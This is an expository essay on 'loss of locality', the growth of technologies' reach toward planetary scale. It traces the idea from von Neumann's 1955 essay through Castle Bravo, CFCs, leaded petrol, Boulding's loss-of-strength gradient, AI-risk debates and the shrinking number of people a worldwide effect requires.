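# Loss of locality: technologies whose effects can span the whole planet

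## The protection that distance gave, and von Neumann's argument that it was ending

For most of history, the harm that one person, firm or state could cause was limited in reach, because the world was very large compared with the effects of any tool. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some people have argued that this protection is disappearing, because the effects of technologies have grown while the Earth has stayed the same size, and it takes fewer people than before to produce an effect that covers it. "Loss of locality" is a descriptive label for this change, not a standard term, and those who make the argument each use their own vocabulary. The earliest full statement of it seems to be John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 magazine essay.

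On the morning of 6 December 1917, the French munitions ship Mont Blanc collided with a Norwegian vessel in the harbour of Halifax, Canada, caught fire, drifted against a pier and blew up with the force of 2.9 kilotons of TNT. According to the Government of Canada's *The Halifax Explosion* (2016), no man-made explosion before the atomic bomb was larger. It killed nearly 2,000 people, most of them within two kilometres, and left few buildings standing within 500 metres. Dartmouth, across the harbour, was also extensively damaged. Places farther away could still help. Nearby communities offered to take in the wounded and the homeless, and Boston had a loaded relief train on its way within hours.

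On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its planners expected 6 megatons and got 15, about 5,000 times the Halifax blast. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the explosion, on an islet in a coral reef, sent huge amounts of fallout into the stratosphere, and the authorities had to evacuate 236 islanders. The Archive also reports that fallout contaminated all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping, and that one of them died that September. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports traces of radioactive material in Australia, India, Japan, the United States and Europe.

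Most of the serious harm from Bravo was still regional, and only a trace of the fallout reached Europe. Even the regional toll is uncertain. Brookings counts 665 overexposed Marshall Islanders, while the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed. But nobody could contain the traces, and they had political consequences that Halifax never had. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) recounts that fallout from this and other tests was reaching people through air, water and food. The first report of the United Nations committee on radiation prepared the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

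### Reach, locality, unilateral action and catastrophe

The *reach* of a technology is the share of the world's people or territory that one use of it can affect. *Locality* means that an action's effects stay within a region small compared with the world. Loss of locality is the growth of reach to a scale comparable with the planet.

A weapon's reach is different from its range. An intercontinental missile has global range because it can hit a city almost anywhere, but the blast from each warhead reaches only a small area. Reach also depends on more than power. The Soviet Union's "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 was more than three times as powerful as Bravo, but the National Security Archive notes that it produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground.

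Bravo was a *unilateral action*, one that a person, group, firm or state can carry out without the consent of those affected. In April 1954 representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations for a halt to the tests or, failing that, for precautions and compensation. The US government conceded that the suggestions were reasonable but replied that the tests served general peace and security. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also rejected a moratorium, arguing that the Soviet Union might use the pause to catch up. Angle Journal's *Global risk* (2015) treats this as a general problem, arguing that the world already tends to spend too little on reducing shared risks and that the shortfall is most urgent where one group alone can develop and use a technology with global repercussions.

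An effect can reach widely without being harmful or large, so the argument needs a threshold of severity for what counts as a *catastrophe*. The usual choice comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which conjectures that at some level of technology civilization is almost certain to be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Bostrom defined "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, the first figure means some 1.2 billion deaths. Halifax and Bravo both fell far short of this threshold. Bostrom deliberately set it below extinction because he thought something well short of the end of humanity would be terrible enough to outweigh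 reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

### Speed, area and the size of the Earth

Von Neumann was a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and on early computers, and in 1955 he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine had asked a group of prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years, under the title "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Most of them described a fabulous future, as Ellenberg (2025) observes in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, but von Neumann wrote about a crisis. *Fortune*'s biographical note described his temperament as "constructive pessimism".

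According to von Neumann, the industrial revolution supplied cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the others more effective. He argued that people mostly used the added speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and other physiological and psychological factors fix how long most undertakings take. Undertakings therefore came to affect larger areas, and firms, armies and states grew to match.

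This process has a limit, and simple geometry that is not in the essay shows how abruptly it arrives. If an undertaking spreads outward from a point on a sphere of radius R and travels a distance d in one day, it covers a share (1 − cos(d/R))/2 of the surface.

- A courier who makes 100 kilometres in the day covers about 0.006 per cent of the Earth.
- A train averaging 50 kilometres an hour gets 1,200 kilometres and covers about 0.9 per cent.
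- An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour could fly 21,600 kilometres, which is farther than the opposite side of the planet, so the share is 100 per cent.

Over short distances, doubling the speed quadruples the area that can be reached in a given time. Once that area is the whole Earth, more speed can only shorten the time needed to reach it. This is presumably why von Neumann's military examples focus so much on time. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side devised a countermeasure.

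Von Neumann claimed that the growth in area had also kept the world safe. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, technology kept gaining territory to work in and political units kept getting larger, which he said allowed societies to absorb the tensions that technical progress caused. He called this expansion an "essential safety factor" but said little about how it worked.

Half a century earlier, the British geographer Halford Mackinder had suggested a mechanism. *The Geographical Pivot of History* (Mackinder, 1904) argued that four centuries of European expansion were over because there was hardly any land left to claim, and that the world had become a closed political system. Social explosions that had once dissipated in unknown space would now be "sharply re-echoed from the far side of the globe". Mackinder compared a shell that falls into an earthwork with one that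 bursts inside a ship. He was writing about political upheavals, whereas von Neumann attributed the problem to technology itself, which would keep pressing against the limit of the Earth's size even after all the land had been claimed.

Together, the two suggest that space protected people because shocks faded with distance and because rivals could expand without taking each other's territory. The second kind of protection was never general, because other people already lived in the places the rivals expanded into. Von Neumann's safety factor therefore protected the industrial powers, not those people. Bostrom remarks that European ocean travel and the military power it carried could count as a civilization-destroying invention for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

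Von Neumann saw the limit first in war. By 1940, he argued, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military setback, and only Russia was big enough. After 1945, better aircraft and communications might alone have made every country too small, and nuclear weapons merely completed the trend. He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

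Von Neumann therefore concluded that the environment for technical progress had become "both undersized and underorganized". The planet is too small, and its political system is underorganized because it consists of territorial states whose authority stops at borders that the effects of their technologies cross. He expected new political forms to become necessary but did not say what they should be. He also conflated range and reach. He wrote of a trend toward affecting the earth as a whole, and then, "to be more exact", of effects that can be projected from any point to any other. Projecting effects between any two points is a matter of range, and describes missiles. Only affecting the earth as a whole is loss of locality, and his best example of it was the climate.

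### Why he thought bans would fail

Von Neumann called prohibiting dangerous technologies while keeping useful ones a "pseudosolution". In his view, technology provides means that can serve any purpose, and the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilize. Helpful and dangerous techniques are such near neighbours, he thought, that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Climate control, for example, would rest on the same knowledge as climatic warfare.

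He had several reasons for thinking that nobody could enforce the separation:

1. The parts of science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping one line of work for good would require stopping all of them.
2. Governments had already tried something similar with military secrets. Secrecy lasted perhaps half a decade. For secrets a few years' lead can be enough, but a ban on a dangerous technology has to last.
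3. Because the harmful technique is close at hand and has military value, whoever breaks the ban gains an advantage over those who keep it. So enforcement has to be worldwide. But an authority able to enforce it worldwide could exist only if the nations had already settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous.
4. Prohibiting invention goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He thought people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

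Restrictions have worked better since 1955 than von Neumann's argument suggests. The atmospheric test ban came in 1963, and states renounced the hostile use of environmental modification in a 1976 convention. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons, which he attributes partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts. These measures restricted a use or access to a material, but they did not suppress a science. Bostrom also stresses how lucky it was that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Von Neumann's argument still looks strong against attempts to ban knowledge, but it is much weaker where a dangerous technique depends on a scarce ingredient that inspectors can count, a possibility he did not consider.

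Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be far better than banning technology, but he doubted that the wish for peace would last. The revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. He also held that "for progress there is no cure". That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year, which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

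Von Neumann's answer is honest but not very reassuring, because small risks compound. If good judgement gave the world a 99 per cent chance each year of avoiding an irreparable mistake, the chance of avoiding one for the 71 years from 1955 to 2026 would be about 49 per cent. This calculation applies only to irreparable mistakes, and von Neumann may well have believed that most mistakes are reparable.

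### The forecasts that failed

Two of the developments that von Neumann used to illustrate the trend have not happened. He suggested that within a few decades energy might cost nothing, like "the unmetered air", and that the chemical industry would then be the main user of coal and oil. In the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025), nuclear power supplies 18 per cent of American electricity in 2025, coal 17 per cent and natural gas 40 per cent. The agency puts the average household electricity price for 2026 at about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

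He also expected that intervention in the climate would probably come within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine. Spreading thin layers of dark material over ice would cost no more than building a railway system had, by his estimate, and the main difficulty was predicting the results, which he thought science would soon be able to do. He had a stake in this. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* traces the American effort to a meeting that von Neumann called in Princeton at the end of 1945. By the early 1970s the US government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification research without convincing results, and it had secretly seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply lines, which also failed. Scientists still could not predict what a large intervention would do. Governments mostly dropped the visionary projects in the mid-1970s.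 Even rainmaking remains doubtful: in the studies that the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed in a recent report, estimates of the extra rain or snow from cloud seeding ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. (Deliberate cooling of the climate is a narrower proposal, and a more practicable one.)

These failures count more against von Neumann as a forecaster of particular technologies than against his claim about how far technology's effects can reach. The same essay mentions that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and this unplanned effect went on to cover the planet. People can disturb the climate without knowing what their actions will do to it, though they would need that knowledge to control it.

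### The argument in its modern form

Later writers kept von Neumann's frame and changed the cast. His actors are governments, above all the United States and the Soviet Union. The modern argument adds small groups and individuals, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The reach of technologies grows.
2. The planet does not.
3. It takes fewer and fewer people to carry out an action with worldwide effects.
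4. Some of the people who are able to act will do so harmfully or by mistake.
5. Defence and coordination do not keep pace.

Therefore the risk of a worldwide catastrophe rises.

The first premise is close to what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the central problem of the century: deeper understanding yields technologies with ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it. The third premise is new. If it is false, the argument reduces to von Neumann's, which is about states and is still worrying. The fourth doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Bravo's designers irradiated fishermen by accident, because they underestimated the yield by a factor of two and a half. Most of the disagreement will probably be about the fifth, because even if the first four are true, the risk could fall if protection improved faster than the means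 of harm.

E. Somanathan, an economist at the Indian Statistical Institute, has put a version of this into a formal model. Somanathan (2026), in *Technology is not a free lunch*, begins with a standard equation for the biosphere as a stock of resources, R, and adds one term at the end:

R(t+1) = R(t) + g(R(t)) − h(Y(t), A(t)) − P(r(t), A(t)) · δ(A(t))

Here g is natural regrowth and h is what production Y uses up at technology level A. The new term is the damage δ from malice, violence or carelessness, multiplied by the probability P that it occurs in a given period. Both δ and P rise with technology, and P falls as regulation, r, increases. Somanathan explains the rise in P by the third premise: when a catastrophic weapon requires many people to cooperate, enough of them are unlikely to join in, but information technology lets smaller and smaller groups acquire the know-how.

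He then makes three assumptions. The first is that the biosphere is finite and production is impossible without it. The second is that above some level of technology, the damage from one event exceeds the entire stock. His example is nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The third is that without regulation, the probability of such an event is already above zero. Once technology has passed that level, the chance that the biosphere survives therefore approaches zero over time unless regulation drives P toward zero. This holds even if the risk never rises.

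If each period's risk is independent, a lasting chance of survival requires P to fall toward zero fast enough that the risks over all future periods add up to a finite total. If the risk is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, it tends to zero, but the total is infinite. The chance of surviving T periods is then 1/(T+1), which also tends to zero. A yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a hundredth of itself every year adds up to 1, and leaves about a 37 per cent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

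## Reach: how an effect comes to cover the planet

Whether the reach of technologies is growing, as the argument's first premise has it, depends on what counts as affecting someone. If a trace of fallout counts, Castle Bravo reached a large part of the world. If only a serious dose of radiation counts, it reached around a thousand people, or about 0.00004 per cent of the 2.7 billion then alive. A figure for reach therefore means little without a threshold:

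reach at threshold s = (people on whom one use of the technology can have an effect of at least s) ÷ (all people alive)

One can calculate the same fraction for territory, and the two fractions can differ a lot because people are concentrated in a small part of the land. An attack on every large city would reach a great many of the world's people but very little of its surface.

Reach is separate from severity, access, likelihood and intent, although popular accounts often confuse them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reproduces a grid of Bostrom's that keeps scope and severity apart. Scope runs from one person to the whole world and on to future generations, and severity from imperceptible to crushing. The Halifax explosion was crushing and local. A coolant leak from a 1970s household refrigerator was global but imperceptible. The refrigerator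 held about 150 grams of a coolant called CFC-12, which, if it leaked, eventually mixed through the whole atmosphere, leaving nearly 180 molecules in every litre of air at sea level. The leak reached everyone on Earth, though by itself it harmed nobody.

Reach is separate from access (who can get the technology), likelihood and intent. Almost any adult can buy a kitchen knife, which reaches one or two people, while only nine states have nuclear weapons. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, a few at a time, whereas a nuclear winter has never happened but could harm almost five billion people, by the figure Grey and Segerie use. The chemists who developed CFCs were looking for a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire.

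### The routes

Most failures stay where they start. A regional crop failure threatens the world only if something carries its effects further. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, therefore treats the spread of a disaster separately from the system that fails, such as the food supply, and from people's failure to prevent or limit the damage. Some events, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, are big enough to affect the whole world directly. For the rest, the paper considers spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, and through networks that people have built. For technologies, it helps to add delivery over distance, in which nothing spreads, and the mass adoption of a single design.

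Delivery is the most laborious way to cover a planet, because every part of the area takes additional work. A one-megaton warhead knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. Doing that to all the land on Earth would take some 960,000 warheads, and the world has roughly 12,000 of all sizes. An attacker trying to harm people would need far fewer, since they would aim at cities, but the effort would still rise with the number of targets.

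Winds carry a released gas around a hemisphere in weeks, with no further human effort. Mixing between the hemispheres takes about a year, so a substance has to last at least that long in the air to spread evenly over the world. CFC-12 lasts about a century, which is long enough, but most of the lead from a car's exhaust falls or washes out of the air within days or weeks. Air also dilutes whatever it carries, so a worldwide effect through the air is usually faint unless the quantity is enormous or the substance acts at very low concentrations.

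Orbit is also a shared medium. In 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites, about 850 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. An object at that height circles the Earth in about 100 minutes, so the debris soon endangered the satellites of every country that used those orbits. It posed almost no risk to people on the ground.

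Something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, can spread across the planet without being diluted, because the last copy can do as much as the first. A single copy needs only 33 doublings to outnumber the people alive today, and whoever releases it has to make only that first copy. The copying slows when suitable hosts run short or when people intervene, and something that needs a rare host may never spread widely.

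In a network, an event's location can matter more than its strength. A study by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, introduced in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), maps active volcanoes against the places where manufacturing and transport are concentrated. A fairly weak eruption near such a place could cause harm worldwide. In a milder case, the container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal in 2021 and held up hundreds of other ships for six days. Firms and governments can reduce this kind of reach by keeping stocks and spare routes, though these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

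With mass adoption, the effect doesn't have to travel, because a flaw in a design used by millions of people is already wherever they are. In 2024 one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike stopped flights, surgeries and bank transactions, with no attacker involved.

The routes can also combine. Avin and colleagues give the examples of a pathogen that travels through airports and a fish virus that ocean currents carry faster than fish could. They also count ideas among the things that copy themselves. Instructions for making something dangerous can spread online, and someone who follows them may then release a home-made pathogen or start cooling the climate on their own. One practical benefit of their scheme is that it groups very different disasters that share a route. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all fill the air with material that blocks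 sunlight, so a way of producing food without much sunlight would help in all three cases.

Whether an actor has to spread an effect itself matters a great deal to the argument about shrinking distance. A state that relies on delivery needs an arsenal in proportion to the area it wants to affect. With the other routes, the wind, the hosts, the network or the customers spread most of the effect, so a small actor can reach the whole planet without resources on that scale.

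### Power and distance

The oldest theory of reach concerns delivery. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed the loss-of-strength gradient, which he summed up as "the further, the weaker". Pickering (2012) explains in *Proximity, maps and conflict* that, under this theory, a state is strongest within its own borders, and the strength it can apply falls with distance from them. Its sphere of influence is the area in which it remains stronger than its rivals.

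Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at home, state B has a strength of 80 at home, and they are 1,000 kilometres apart. Each loses 5 units of strength for every 100 kilometres from home. A can bring only 50 units to B's territory, so B is safe there. The two are equally strong 700 kilometres from A, which is where A's sphere of influence ends. If the loss drops to 1 unit per 100 kilometres, A can bring 90 units to B's territory, more than B has at home. B then loses what Boulding called unconditional viability, although neither state has become stronger at home.

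In general, a state that is stronger than another by D units can overpower the weaker state on its home territory up to D/c kilometres away, where c is the strength lost per kilometre.

| Strength lost per 100 km | What A can bring to B, 1,000 km away | Distance up to which A can overpower a state of strength 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 400 km |
| 2 | 80 | 1,000 km |
| 1 | 90 | 2,000 km |
| 0.1 | 99 | 20,000 km |

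No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart, so at the lowest rate of loss a state of strength 80 is not safe from A anywhere. A state of strength 99 is still safe at any distance over 1,000 kilometres. As transport costs fall, weak states therefore become vulnerable long before states that are nearly as strong as A.

Boulding thought the gradient was flattening, partly because of "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile" (quoted in Military Wiki). Pickering notes that Boulding later decided that a state's power was virtually impossible to quantify, so the 100 and the 80 above are only illustrations. But researchers can measure distance and war, and Pickering did so for every pair of states from 1946 to 2001. This gave 553,274 observations, one for each pair in each year, of which 294 were wars. Using ten measures of distance, Pickering concluded that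 distance remained important to conflict. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars who forget the gradient misjudge the relative power of two states.

These findings are compatible with Boulding's remark about projectiles, because distance still protects people fairly well against occupation but rather badly against bombardment. An occupying army needs food, fuel and replacements along the whole route for as long as it stays, whereas a missile needs supplies only where it is launched.

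The political scientist John Herz thought bombardment was enough to undo the modern state. According to Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, he held that states could claim authority over a territory because they could defend it, which gave the territory a "hard shell". The idea goes back to Leibniz, who defined a sovereign as someone who could constrain his subjects by force and whom no superior power could constrain in the same way. A state too small to defend itself did not qualify. The League of Nations still applied a similar test in the 1920s, and turned down Liechtenstein.

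Herz's *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) argues that economic blockade, ideological propaganda and above all air war had begun to crack the territorial state's defensive shell, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it. Its notes cite Samuel Johnson and Benjamin Franklin, who saw this coming two centuries earlier. Johnson wrote that against an army in the clouds "neither walls, nor mountains, nor seas, could afford security". Franklin, after watching a balloon go up in Paris in 1783, wondered what prince could afford to cover a whole country with troops in case ten thousand men came down from the sky. Herz also recalls the poet Ariosto's despair at gunpowder, which had wrecked the world of the knights. People could respond to gunpowder by organizing defence on a larger scale. After the hydrogen bomb there was little room left to do so, which is another form of von Neumann's point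 about the size of the Earth.

As Stirk recounts, Herz called his earlier essay somewhat rash in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968) and described a "new territoriality", helped by intercontinental missiles, which made bases on other countries' soil less important. He doubted that it would last, but so far it has. The United Nations had 82 members at the end of 1957 and has 193 now. Governments, including those with nuclear weapons, also still fight over land. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026) suggests that the behaviour of nuclear-armed states varies so much because an arsenal can make a state less dependent on territory for its security, and so readier to compromise, only if the arsenal is mature and politics at home allow it.

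Herz was right that borders no longer stop an attack, but probably wrong about what would follow. A weapon's ability to cross a border doesn't mean its effects can reach the whole planet. A worldwide effect needs either very many missiles or some other way to spread, such as smoke in the upper atmosphere.

### From the stone to AI

Writers often express the claim that reach keeps growing as a list of weapons. The philosopher Theodor Adorno gave an early version in 1966, when he wrote that no universal history leads from savagery to humanitarianism, but that there is one "leading from the slingshot to the megaton bomb". *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) quotes this passage in a study of Herz and other nuclear critics.

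Grey and Segerie extend the list to AI. They describe the idea as technology increasing the "harm impact radius", and credit the sequence to a June 2023 debate in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The table shows the sequence's figures for how many people one person could harm, next to rough estimates of the world's population at the time.

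| Tool | People harmed | World population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Stone Age | 5 | about 5 million | 0.0001% |
| Bomb, a few hundred years ago | 100 | about 600 million | 0.00002% |
| Nuclear weapon, 1945 | 250,000 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% |
| Nuclear winter, today | almost 5 billion | 8 billion | 60% |
| Transformative AI | everyone | 8 billion | 100% |

The number of people harmed rises at every step, but the share of humanity harmed does not. Five people were a larger share of the Stone Age population than a hundred were of the population in the age of gunpowder. Measured by share, which is what matters here, reach fell over thousands of years even as weapons improved, and nearly all of its growth comes in the last few rows.

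Those rows measure different things. The figure for 1945 is for one weapon, while a nuclear winter would follow a war in which states used many. The cause of death also changes, from blast, fire and radiation in one city to worldwide hunger after smoke has dimmed the sun. One person with one bomb cannot cause a nuclear winter. The final row is an assumption. Grey and Segerie write that if transformative AI overshadows every earlier tool, one person's misuse of it could potentially harm everyone. That may prove true, but it isn't evidence of a trend. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *MUNK DEBATE ON AI (COMMENTARY)*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster rejected Tegmark's claim that AI's potential for damage is unparalleled, and they found the panel's arguments largely speculative.

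The sequence is also made of extreme cases. Most estimates put the combined deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki below 250,000. The figure in the sequence is closer to what a similar bomb might do to the best possible target. Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* gives a simulated result of 263,000 dead and 512,000 injured for a Hiroshima-size bomb above Manhattan. In Horgan and Mueller's *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller complains that people inflate even this to eight million, when such a bomb might kill 263,000 "in some circumstances". States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and only two were attacks on cities.

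The rock at the Stone Age end of the list is an oddly mild choice, since a person with a torch could do more damage. The widest-reaching harms of earlier centuries came from disease, which merchants, soldiers and colonists spread unknowingly. Grey and Segerie themselves mention that the Black Death killed a third of Europe's population. If the middle row were a ship carrying plague instead of a bomb, the rise across the list would look much less smooth.

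### Did typical reach grow too?

There is no good dataset on the reach of technologies in general, and the sequence is no substitute for one. But the widest reach available could grow even if the typical reach of a new technology never changed. Suppose that in every age, one invention in 10,000 makes worldwide harm possible. After 100 inventions, the chance that at least one has done so is about 1 per cent; after 1,000, it is about 10 per cent; and after 50,000, it is over 99 per cent.

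Growth in the maximum reach of technology is nearly enough for the modern argument, because one technology with catastrophic reach is a serious matter however many others have only local effects. But if only the maximum grew, there would be a short list of technologies to worry about, and a government might hope to deal with them one by one, whereas if reach grew in every field, the list would keep getting longer.

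Typical reach has probably grown much more for slight effects than for serious ones. Someone who posts a photograph or publishes software can now slightly affect strangers on every continent, but serious harm from a single act is still mostly local. In AI, for example, Grey and Segerie point to a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which systems caused harm or nearly did. The individual and local harms they describe include car crashes, biased decisions about loans and jobs, and leaks of private data, all far from the last row of the table.

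Maximum reach can also fall. The largest bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in the mid-1980s at around 70,000, several times today's number, and militaries came to prefer smaller warheads as missiles became more accurate. A weaker version of the popular premise still holds. The most that a technology can do has grown enormously since 1945, though in jumps and with some reversals, and most technologies have seen no comparable growth.

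### Thomas Midgley's two inventions

The American engineer Thomas Midgley is often blamed for doing more damage to the atmosphere than anyone else in history. In 1921, while working for General Motors, he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1928 he and two colleagues developed CFC-12 as a refrigerant. Lead from exhausts poisoned people, especially children, in cities all over the world. CFCs rose into the stratosphere and thinned the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom they released could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

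The worldwide effect of leaded petrol depended on many people, though it looks like the work of one. Motor and oil companies had to sell the petrol, drivers had to buy it, and officials had to permit it. Officials had a clear chance to refuse after workers at a refinery in New Jersey went mad and died in 1924. The makers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General convened a conference and then a committee, which found no good reason for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926.

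The two inventions also spread their effects across the world in different ways. Leaded petrol did so almost entirely through mass adoption. Some of the lead drifted as far as Greenland, but most settled much nearer the road, and cities everywhere had the problem because they all had cars. CFCs spread through both mass adoption and the movement of the air. Gas from every leaking refrigerator reached the whole planet, but in amounts so small that no single owner could have harmed the ozone layer or saved it. CFC-12 peaked around the start of this century at some 540 parts per trillion of the atmosphere, as much as nearly 80 billion refrigerators of the kind described above would have held, though much of it came from spray cans, air conditioners and foam.

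If "one use" of leaded petrol means burning one tankful, its reach was small, and the worldwide harm was the sum of many local harms. Its reach was worldwide only if "one use" means the decision to put the product on the market. The argument about shrinking distance requires the narrower meaning, because it concerns people who can impose an effect on the world without the agreement of others. Midgley could not do that, because the worldwide harm depended on hundreds of millions of people using the fuel, most of them unaware of the harm they were adding to.

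Worldwide adoption is slow, which gives others time to object, though they may take decades to do so. Chemists identified the threat CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed to cut CFCs in 1987. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly a century after workers making the lead additive died in New Jersey. A few large companies made most of both products, so governments did not have to persuade every driver and refrigerator owner. Automatic software updates don't allow the same delay, because users have agreed to them in advance and a single firm can change what millions of machines do on the same morning.

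## Unilateral power: how few people a worldwide effect requires

People who worry about technology often merge the claim that the most powerful actors can do more than they used to with the claim that weak actors can now do things that once took a strong one. Von Neumann made the first claim, and the hydrogen bomb had already proved him right. The claim about weak actors is the third premise of the modern argument, and it needs its own evidence, because the Soviet Union's ability to build the Tsar Bomba implies nothing about what ten people in a rented garage can do. The two claims also call for different remedies, since bargaining is at least possible among nine nuclear-armed governments but not with everyone who owns a computer.

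### Counting the people

One way to distinguish claims about unilateral power is to ask how many people must cooperate in a worldwide effect, or consent to it, before it can happen. The first atomic bombs required the cooperation of an enormous number of people. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates that the project employed about one in every thousand American workers at its peak and used about 0.2% of US GDP. The same share of today's American workforce would be some 170,000 people. Most of the workers did not know what they were building, so a project can need many workers without needing nearly as many people who agree with its purpose.

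Using a technology can take far fewer people than building it. A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, although officers still have to carry out the order. The leaders of a large software firm need engineers to write a change and staff to release it, but automatic updates let them install it without asking customers. Employees can still object, resign or talk to journalists. A laboratory team may have only five or ten members, but it usually needs approval from a funder and a safety committee unless it is willing to break the rules.

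A person working alone needs no one's cooperation, so no one can prevent the act by refusing to help. In May 2000 a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman, released the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email to millions of computers around the world within days. It overwrote files, and companies and parliaments had to shut down their mail systems. Few people acting alone have had effects this widespread, but the harm was mostly expense and annoyance.

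The number of people required matters because each additional participant can quit, make a mistake or call the police. If each member of a plot independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away in a given year, a person acting alone has a 98 per cent chance of lasting the year undiscovered. The chance falls to 67 per cent for a plot of 20 and to less than 2 per cent for a plot of 200. This arithmetic applies to people hiding from the law. A government can involve many more people in a secret project because it can protect the project with guards, prisons and cover stories.

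### How the count falls

As a technology gets cheaper, fewer people have to approve the spending on it. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, so a project that once needed a government budget can now be paid for with a credit card. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) argued in *When Technology Overtakes Security* that the means of mass killing would follow the same path, first becoming possible and some time later becoming cheap, since "today's Ph.D. theses are tomorrow's high-school science-fair projects". But not every price falls like this, and no private group has built a nuclear weapon in the eighty years since Hiroshima.

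Publishing a discovery reduces the number of people needed to use it, because readers no longer have to recruit the researchers who made it or anyone equally skilled. The philosopher Vincent Müller thought the internet had made this a new kind of danger. In *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (2006), he pointed out that digital copies are identical, unlimited in number, cheap, fast and hard to trace. He proposed that nobody should spread information whose use would always be wrong, such as a way to kill all life on Earth at once.

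Skill is harder to copy than text, but a programmer can build it into a tool. Schneier's name for this is *technique propagation*. As Udell (2000), in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies*, explains, it is one of three things that make crime on computers different, along with automation and the ability to act at a distance. One clever person finds a weakness and writes a program that exploits it, and anyone can then run the program. In the words of *Secrets and Lies*, "only the first attacker has to be skilled". A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door. Schneier, in *Class Breaks*, contrasts this with the electronic locks in hotels, where a person who finds a flaw in the design can make a card that opens every door, and by publishing the software can let everyone else do so too. (Repairs spread in the same way, as Udell notes.)

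In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, considers the claim partly bravado, but the seven understood the systems they described. The "script kiddies" who came after them ran other people's attack programs and understood very little. Schneier describes this as a gap between skill and ability, which AI is widening because it can carry out attacks with little direction.

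He adds that the gap removes a moral safeguard. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet few of them use that knowledge to kill, because their long training also teaches them an ethical code. This is plausible, though training probably also filters people out, since someone eager to hurt people would first have to behave well for years in front of teachers who can fail them. Neither effect is reliable, as one of the men who released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 for the cult Aum Shinrikyo was a heart surgeon.

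Services for hire also reduce the number of accomplices needed, because contractors can do some of the work. A contractor needs only a plausible order and payment, while an accomplice has to share the purpose or at least keep quiet about it. Some criminals rent out networks of hijacked computers by the hour to customers who could not have assembled one themselves. However, an honest contractor can become suspicious and refuse.

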